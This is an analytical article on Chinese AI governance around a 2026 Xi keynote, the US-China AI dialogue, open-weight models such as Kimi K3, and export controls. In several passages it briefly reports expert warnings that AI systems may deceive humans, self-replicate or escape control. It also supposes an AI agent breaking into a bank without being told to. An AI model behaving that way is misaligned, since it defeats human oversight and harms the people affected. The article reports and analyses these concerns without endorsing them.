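*Kekong*, or "controllable", is just as flexible. Sheehan says its meaning has changed over time. In the 2010s it expressed a vague idea that the Chinese state should control the technology its AI depends on. In the early 2020s, Chinese documents began to refer explicitly to humanity losing control of AI. More recently, the word has also been used in connection with industrial machinery. Arcesati says it can also refer to political control and cybersecurity.

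A system can be controllable in one sense but not another. A chatbot that runs on Chinese chips and never discusses forbidden subjects would be controllable to an official who cares about foreign suppliers or political content, but it might still deceive its users or interfere with attempts to shut it down. An American model that did neither of those things but discussed forbidden subjects would be controllable to a safety researcher and not to that official.

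The oldest phrase in the series is therefore the least informative. The 2017 plan and the keynote both call for AI that is *anquan*, *kekao* (reliable) and *kekong*, but the three words may have meant different things in the two years. In 2017, dependence on foreign technology was probably a large part of the concern. The meaning is clearer in one part of the keynote, where Xi started his second observation with *anquan kekong* and went on to ask that AI remain under human control. He did not explain the term when he used it again about China's own policy, where it could easily cover political control too.

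### Whether Xi meant what safety researchers mean

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". She writes in DigiChina's forum that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it only out of duty, whereas Xi gave inherent and secondary risks a prominent place. She thinks China's progress explains the change. When Chinese models lagged, officials saw the safety of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which companies build products, as a distant problem, and regulating the products seemed enough. Now that the models are approaching the frontier, in her view, China has to engage with other countries' concerns to be a credible leader. She cites as an example the Global Call for AI Red Lines, in which more than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state asked the UN in 2025 for binding limits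 on AI.

Lu's explanation is plausible, but the placement of the passage is weak evidence for it, because security probably came second in the keynote to match the order of Xi's four foreign-policy initiatives. The 8 July speech at a science conference, a few days before the keynote, is better evidence, because Lu noticed more substantial attention to AI safety there too. She leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic. China also has a commercial reason to sound careful, because foreign governments are more likely to adopt Chinese models if they trust them.

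Arcesati accepts that Xi's mention of loss of control was new, but doubts that it shows concern about alignment. An alignment failure occurs when an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, even if nobody misuses it. She finds one hint of such a concern in the phrase "inherent risks", which could refer to flaws in how developers design models. This is weak evidence because the governance framework's examples of inherent risk include poor training data, which is a problem for simple systems such as spam filters as well as for highly advanced ones.

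She also points to an essay that the party's main theory journal published the day before the keynote. Sheehan gives its title as "Let Technology Forever Remain a Tool of Humans", and Xi called AI a "trusted tool for humanity" in the speech. On Arcesati's reading, the essay extends human control to include preserving human judgement and power. People could lose these even if AI systems worked as their makers intended, for example if judges began to approve whatever sentence a program suggested.

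Scientists close to China's leadership know the narrower meaning well, which is some evidence on the other side. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who briefed the Politburo in April 2025, spoke at WAIC that July. According to Concordia AI, he warned that once AI is in charge of its own training, it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". In the same week, Xue Lan, who had chaired the committee behind the 2021 ethical norms, signed a statement by Chinese and foreign experts warning that future systems "may deceive humans and escape our control". The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a leading Chinese research institute, also published a framework with red lines for deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research by AI systems. The institute and its partners tested 18 models against it.

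Xi's advisers therefore almost certainly knew what safety researchers mean by loss of control, but Xi may not have meant the same thing. He could have meant the industrial sense that Sheehan mentions, though that fits less well in a sentence about the speed of AI. The phrase is probably meant to be broad. It at least includes people losing control of AI, and nothing in the speech narrows it to alignment.

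Graylin and colleagues, who visited Shanghai for the conference, doubt that the concern has much practical effect. They found that Chinese regulators focused mainly on information security and content, and paid much less attention to catastrophic misuse or systems that escape human control. They concluded that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to gain support, and contrasted them with proposals for joint work against bad actors in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. Their assessment is more accurate for Chinese rules than for the views of Chinese scientists.

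### Rules for models and agents

Chinese companies must submit AI models to the Cyberspace Administration for content security tests before releasing them to the public, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*. Government rules on how companies label training data also help keep politically sensitive material from influencing a model's answers. Because content tests examine what a model will say, they are much less useful for finding out whether it can, for example, break into a power company's network.

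Sheehan reports that China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI was mainly about harmful content, with some material on data, cybersecurity and tampering with models. Official talk of emergency response can therefore mislead in the same way, by suggesting plans for a dangerous AI system.

The keynote may change this. In the DigiChina forum, Schaefer predicts more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter limits on what Chinese companies can release. Whether her forecast comes true is the best practical test of Xi's words, because capability tests would take companies time and money and might delay their strongest models. For comparison, Lu describes China's requirements for foundation models as modest.

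By July 2025, 22 Chinese companies had also signed voluntary safety commitments covering testing, dedicated safety teams and transparency about models. Concordia AI found that the published accounts of how they were carrying these out were fairly generic. The 2025 version of the commitments dropped earlier references to agents and robots, a year before agents became a main theme of WAIC.

The Chair's Statement has more on the most capable models. Its eighth point, in Jiemian's text, concerns threats to finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport, so the main worry seems to be hacking. The statement calls for AI to remain under human control but doesn't mention "loss of control". If that phrase signalled a new policy, China's own 15-point document would have been an obvious place to develop it.

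On agents, the statement calls for stronger "endogenous security capacity" and for measures against risks "derived from their application". These are almost certainly the same two ideas as Xi's inherent and secondary risks, in different English words. For agents, this means building safeguards into the software and monitoring what happens when people use it. An agent that books travel, for example, might need a built-in spending limit and a record of every purchase.

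The Cyberspace Administration released a separate initiative on the global governance of AI agents the same week. It covers trust in agents and their ability to work with one another, according to the Sinica Podcast's notes. Costigan points out that it has a section on "respecting diverse governance models", which is close to the 2023 initiative's respect for differences between countries' policies. A government could accept the whole initiative and still choose how to regulate agents.

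Discussions at WAIC were more practical. At the smaller sessions Samm Sacks attended, participants asked whether agents should have legal liability, whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers from manufacture to disposal, and how consent to the use of personal data can work when an agent acts for its owner. Most of these questions are about accountability, but they are also relevant to loss of control, because people must be able to identify a misbehaving agent before they can stop it.

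It is also unclear who would enforce stricter rules. On the podcast, Sacks and Paul Triolo discussed whether the Cyberspace Administration, the economic planning agency or some new body is responsible for AI safety in China, and the show notes describe the question as unanswered. Testing for dangerous capabilities would be very different work for an agency that specialises in censorship.

### The dialogue with the United States

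China and the United States held their first official AI dialogue in Geneva in 2024, and it achieved little. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted.

The two governments agreed to try again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that US treasury secretary Scott Bessent spoke afterwards of a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", and that China's foreign ministry confirmed plans for an intergovernmental dialogue. Bessent's aim was narrower than preventing loss of control, because it concerned who has the models rather than how they behave.

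AI talks did take place that September, as part of a trade negotiation. Vice Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York on 20 September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has only one sentence on the AI discussions. Bessent said the two sides would meet again but gave no further details, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026).

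The governments announced the results a few days later, when Xi visited Washington. They would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Analysts in the article saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

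The announcements also have translation problems. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said both sides had agreed on the term. China's State Council published nearly the same sentences with "AI" throughout. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. Both call it the "next" exchange, so the governments apparently count the New York talks as the first.

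The incident channel is the most concrete result, but its rules are still unclear. Berkowitz noted that neither government had explained which incidents would justify using it. In mid-November, there was still no public information about who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). For example, it is not clear whether Beijing would have to report a Chinese AI agent breaking into an American bank without being told to, or how quickly.

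American and Chinese leaders now use similar language about control. During the Washington visit, Xi said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). In November, Bessent spoke of "keeping human judgement firmly in command of the technology" and said the dialogue would let the two countries compare how they test advanced models before release, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Neither government has promised to slow down. In September, two months after the keynote, China's foreign ministry dismissed calls to slow work on frontier models and argued that fearmongering would disrupt global AI governance. This position fits Xi's image of AI as a horse that should run both fast and steadily, but it rules out one of the most direct responses to the danger he described.

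Trump gave CBS a different reason not to slow down. He didn't mind guardrails, he said, but did not want regulation to leave the United States behind China, which he said had no such restrictions. That is wrong, because China requires content tests, though he would have a better case if he meant rules on dangerous capabilities.

The two presidents met again at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety and again for human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In the reports from both Washington and Shenzhen, Xi used the 2021 formula rather than the newer phrase about loss of control.

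On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), a commentary for the Chinese business publication Caixin, still listed the November round of the dialogue as upcoming. There appears to be no public report that the round has taken place. Abiri proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This would suit both sides' stated aims, since Bessent wants to compare testing practices and Xi has asked for more precise regulation.

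## Open models and the objection to technology restrictions

American export controls had already complicated the 2024 dialogue in Geneva. In the keynote, Xi argued against them in general terms, saying that countries should share AI openly and should not restrict it in the name of national security. Both positions suit China, whose companies have strong models to give away but too few advanced chips to train new ones.

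### The wording from 2023 to 2026

These are the closest matching clauses in the official English texts.

| Document | On sharing AI | On restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 initiative | "make AI technologies available to the public under open-source terms" | Opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" |
| 2025 action plan | "enable the open flow of non-sensitive technology resources" | "reduce and remove technology barriers" |
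| Keynote, 2026 | "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" | "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" |
| Chair's Statement, 2026 | "encourage in a responsible manner the joint development of open-source ecosystems" | "preserve the stability of AI industrial and supply chains" |

Xi's line on open source is softer than the 2023 one, at least in English, because encouraging something is weaker than calling on countries to do it. But Sheehan, presumably going by the Chinese text, describes the 2023 line as "encouraging" open source too, so much of the difference may come from translation. He also warns that "openness" in Chinese official language often refers to trade and investment, so only the first item in Xi's list is clearly about software.

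The 2025 action plan, in the text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is much more detailed. It calls for shared technical documentation and compatible open-source products. It also limits the free flow of technology to "non-sensitive" resources but does not define the term, so a government could withhold any model it considered sensitive and still claim to follow the plan.

The objection to restrictions changed more. In 2023 China objected to particular acts, including forming "exclusive groups" and disrupting supply chains, according to the initiative's text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In 2026 Xi mentioned none of these acts and objected instead to the reason governments give for them. His complaint was narrower but more obviously aimed at the United States. Sheehan calls the line a "not too subtle dig". It is sharper than the 2025 plan, although Li Qiang complained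 about chip shortages in his speech that year.

Chinese officials regularly make the same complaint, though it carried more authority coming from Xi. China had made it in its 2021 paper on military AI, and Ng and Chan (2026), in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, reported Xi as "reiterating" an objection. Six weeks before the keynote, a commerce ministry spokeswoman accused Washington of abusing export controls "under the pretext of national security", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). A few days after the keynote, Foreign Minister Wang Yi asked visiting members of the European Parliament not to overstretch the concept of security in trade.

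### American controls on chips and models

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022 to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies for frontier AI. China released its 2023 initiative a day after Washington tightened the rules to cover Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips, the International Business Times reported. The timing was probably a coincidence, but it made the chip restrictions an obvious target of the initiative's complaint about coercive measures.

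The United States has relaxed its controls as well as tightened them. In December 2025 Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 to China. The resulting rule took effect on 15 January 2026 and lets officials approve such exports case by case, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). But Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026) refers to Beijing's own "hard line on NVIDIA chip imports", which is hard to reconcile with a complaint about being denied them.

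On 12 June 2026 the United States extended its export controls from chips to AI models. The Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Xi spoke five weeks later, so his phrase "in the field of AI" may well have covered models as well as chips. The notes to the Sinica Podcast list Mythos as China's top grievance for its talks with the United States.

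The chip controls have had an effect. Engineers whom Graylin and colleagues met in Shanghai estimated that Huawei's AI chips are roughly two generations behind the international leaders. Chinese laboratories therefore still train their best models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they access through partners abroad. Graylin concludes that the controls measurably hinder Chinese companies, but that the companies have now adapted so thoroughly that further tightening will achieve less.

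### Kimi K3

The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, the day before the keynote. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) described it as the largest open-weight language model available, much larger than DeepSeek V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. When Xi spoke, nobody outside the company could download it yet. Moonshot published the weights ten days later, and Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) gives the final size as 2.8 trillion parameters in a 1.56-terabyte file.

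In Moonshot's own benchmarks, K3 came close to the leading American models on several coding and agent tasks but did not beat them on every task. According to the Sinica Podcast's notes, it was arguably the fourth Chinese model near the frontier in a month.

DigiChina called the launch "seemingly coordinated" with WAIC. The timing helped Xi, who could recommend open source to foreign leaders just after a Chinese company had promised a very large open-source model. But any company with a new model would want to launch it just before the country's biggest AI fair, so the date is weak evidence that the government arranged it.

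K3 may also show that open models can depend on restricted hardware. Paul Triolo, writing with Graylin, reports an allegation that Moonshot used Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia. If true, one of the best advertisements for China's open approach relied on American chips that Washington was trying to keep from Chinese companies.

The model is also less open than its predecessor. For Kimi K2, Moonshot required only that very large commercial users display the model's name. Under K3's licence, a company that sells access to AI models must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates earn over $20 million in any 12 months. Willison gives Moonshot credit for calling the model "open weight" rather than "open source". A university or health ministry that could afford the computers could still run K3 without asking permission.

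### Two readings of Xi's line on open source

Kendra Schaefer finds the line notable because Xi recommitted to open source even though Chinese companies face pressure to close their models. Rising training costs make it tempting to keep a model private and charge for it, and more powerful models are riskier to release. She thinks Xi did so because Chinese models are popular abroad and cheap American alternatives are scarce, which gives Beijing a rare chance to get other countries to build on Chinese technology.

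Sheehan reads the line as a restatement of the status quo rather than a major update in either direction. He would have expected more or stronger endorsements if China's leaders were completely committed to open models, because these models are their best selling point abroad. Xi's closing remarks about adapting to changing circumstances added to Sheehan's doubts.

Neither Schaefer nor Sheehan sees a change of policy. She compares the speech with recent speculation that China would abandon open source, while he compares it with earlier Chinese documents. They differ only on how firm the commitment to open source is, and the texts support Sheehan's view.

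The Chair's Statement, released the same day, is more guarded about open source than Xi was. In Jiemian's version, it encourages open source "in a responsible manner", respects the "independent choices of enterprises" and calls for sound protection of intellectual property. The first phrase would allow a regulator to stop a dangerous release, and the second would allow a company to keep a profitable model closed. The 2025 plan also mentioned safety guidelines for open-source communities, but in a separate clause, whereas the new statement attaches its condition directly to the encouragement.

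Companies are already making those choices. The heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that the government had not pressed them to close their models, and described Alibaba's more closed approach to some of its models as a business decision. K3's licence also reflects business concerns, since it lets Moonshot seek payment from the companies that profit most from hosting the model. Cost, the first pressure Schaefer identified, is therefore affecting how companies release their models.

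Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance and contributed to the same collection, thinks the debate about weights is almost irrelevant. In Loke's view, China has committed itself to a broader openness that includes sharing know-how and infrastructure, and will probably govern open models through testing and risk tiers rather than ban them. This is a plausible account of Beijing's strategy, but a ministry that wants to run a model on its own computers needs the weights, and a general policy of openness would not replace them.

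### China's own possible limits

Ten days before the keynote, Reuters reported that Chinese officials were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models. The commerce ministry was apparently leading the talks, which included Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai, according to Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026). Nusca's *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the talks covered open and closed models, including some unreleased ones.

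Four days after Xi's speech, the Financial Times reported that the ministry was still consulting companies on tighter export controls. The controls could cover training data and chip designs as well as models, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026).

China seems to have restricted AI specialists more than AI models. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (May 2026) reported that some specialists at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. Like the Reuters story, it relied on anonymous sources. If it is right, China was already restricting the movement of know-how when Xi called for sharing.

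The evidence on model restrictions concerns proposals. Moonshot published K3's weights six days after the Financial Times story, so no general ban was in force then, and China appears not to have announced one by early December. Graylin offers three explanations for why the press reports differed from what the laboratories told him: the laboratories did not yet know, officials disagreed among themselves, or the planned limits were narrower than a move to closed weights. The third seems most likely, because officials could restrict a few unreleased models without changing the rest of the open-source policy.

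Their motive is also uncertain. Trivium China thinks Beijing wants to be able to control, as Washington can, who uses dangerous tools such as Mythos. Rebecca Arcesati says it is unclear whether officials are worried about safety or about losing technology to foreigners.

Such limits would not contradict the wording of the Chinese documents. Xi opposed *overstretching* national security, which implies that some use of it is legitimate, and the 2025 plan made an exception for sensitive technology. But the American government also considers its controls legitimate, and none of the Chinese documents includes a test for when a restriction is overstretched. If Beijing stopped Alibaba from releasing a model because foreign hackers might misuse it, Chinese officials would find it hard to explain why Washington could not do the same with Mythos.

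They would have a better argument about geographical reach. American rules limit what companies in other countries may do with American chips, whereas a ban on exporting Chinese models would mainly restrict Chinese companies. That distinction would weaken if China adopted another idea under discussion, to stop foreign chipmakers from making chips that Huawei, Alibaba or ByteDance designed.

Limiting foreign access to Chinese models would hurt the countries Xi was addressing, among others. Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* notes that limits could undermine Beijing's offer of open models as a development tool for poorer countries. Those countries could keep the weights they had downloaded, but they would fall further behind with each new model that China held back.

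### The American rule of November 2026

A US rule on the use of foreign data centres took effect on 19 November, the day Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen. It is meant to stop companies from getting around chip controls by renting computing power in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

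An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, far fewer than a company would use to train a leading model. Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work among linked data centres. Operators already above it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

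The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia had signed the WAICO treaty in July. The American government cited the risk of smuggling to China, and nothing suggests that it chose these three for joining WAICO. But the rule gives the governments it affects their own reason to object to American restrictions, which makes Xi's complaint more useful to Chinese diplomats.

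The rule could also slow the release of open models, since Chinese laboratories depend on foreign data centres to train their best ones. How much will depend partly on Chinese hardware. Triolo, writing in the collection by Graylin and colleagues before the rule came out, expected more Chinese-made computing clusters to be available by the end of 2026. He thought Huawei's largest system could be "a game changer" once leading developers had tested it.

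China replied on 17 November in almost the same words as Xi's keynote. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the United States had "repeatedly overstretched the concept of national security", and accused it of economic coercion and of interfering in China's trade with other countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry accused Washington of having "generalized" the concept. "Overstretched" and "generalized" are probably both translations of *fanhua*, the word Xi used in July.

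Days before the presidents met, the commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). China does not appear to have acted on the threat by early December, when Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill.

### Chinese models in American companies

After K3's launch, the Trump administration was also reportedly considering ways to keep Chinese open-weight models out of the American market, including an executive order and a trade blacklist of the companies. On the Sinica Podcast, Triolo and Samm Sacks said that none of the available legal tools fit the problem well. A blacklist can stop Americans from selling to Moonshot, for example, but it is much less suited to stopping them from using a model already on thousands of computers.

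A ban would also hurt American companies. Many now depend on cheap Chinese AI, according to Semafor. The notes to the Sinica Podcast cite a claim that about 80% of the companies backed by Andreessen Horowitz, a large American venture capital firm, run on Chinese open models. Start-ups have more reason than most businesses to look for cheap models, so that figure is a poor guide to American companies in general.

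The Chinese and American governments both say they support open models, and each would prefer the world to use its own. Trump's 2025 AI plan aimed for the United States to have "leading open models founded on American values", according to Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025).

In October 2026 China's commerce ministry objected to American sanctions on Chinese AI companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). It could easily object to a ban on Chinese models in the same way, but that argument would be awkward if Beijing went ahead with its own limits, which could also cut American companies off from the newest Chinese models.
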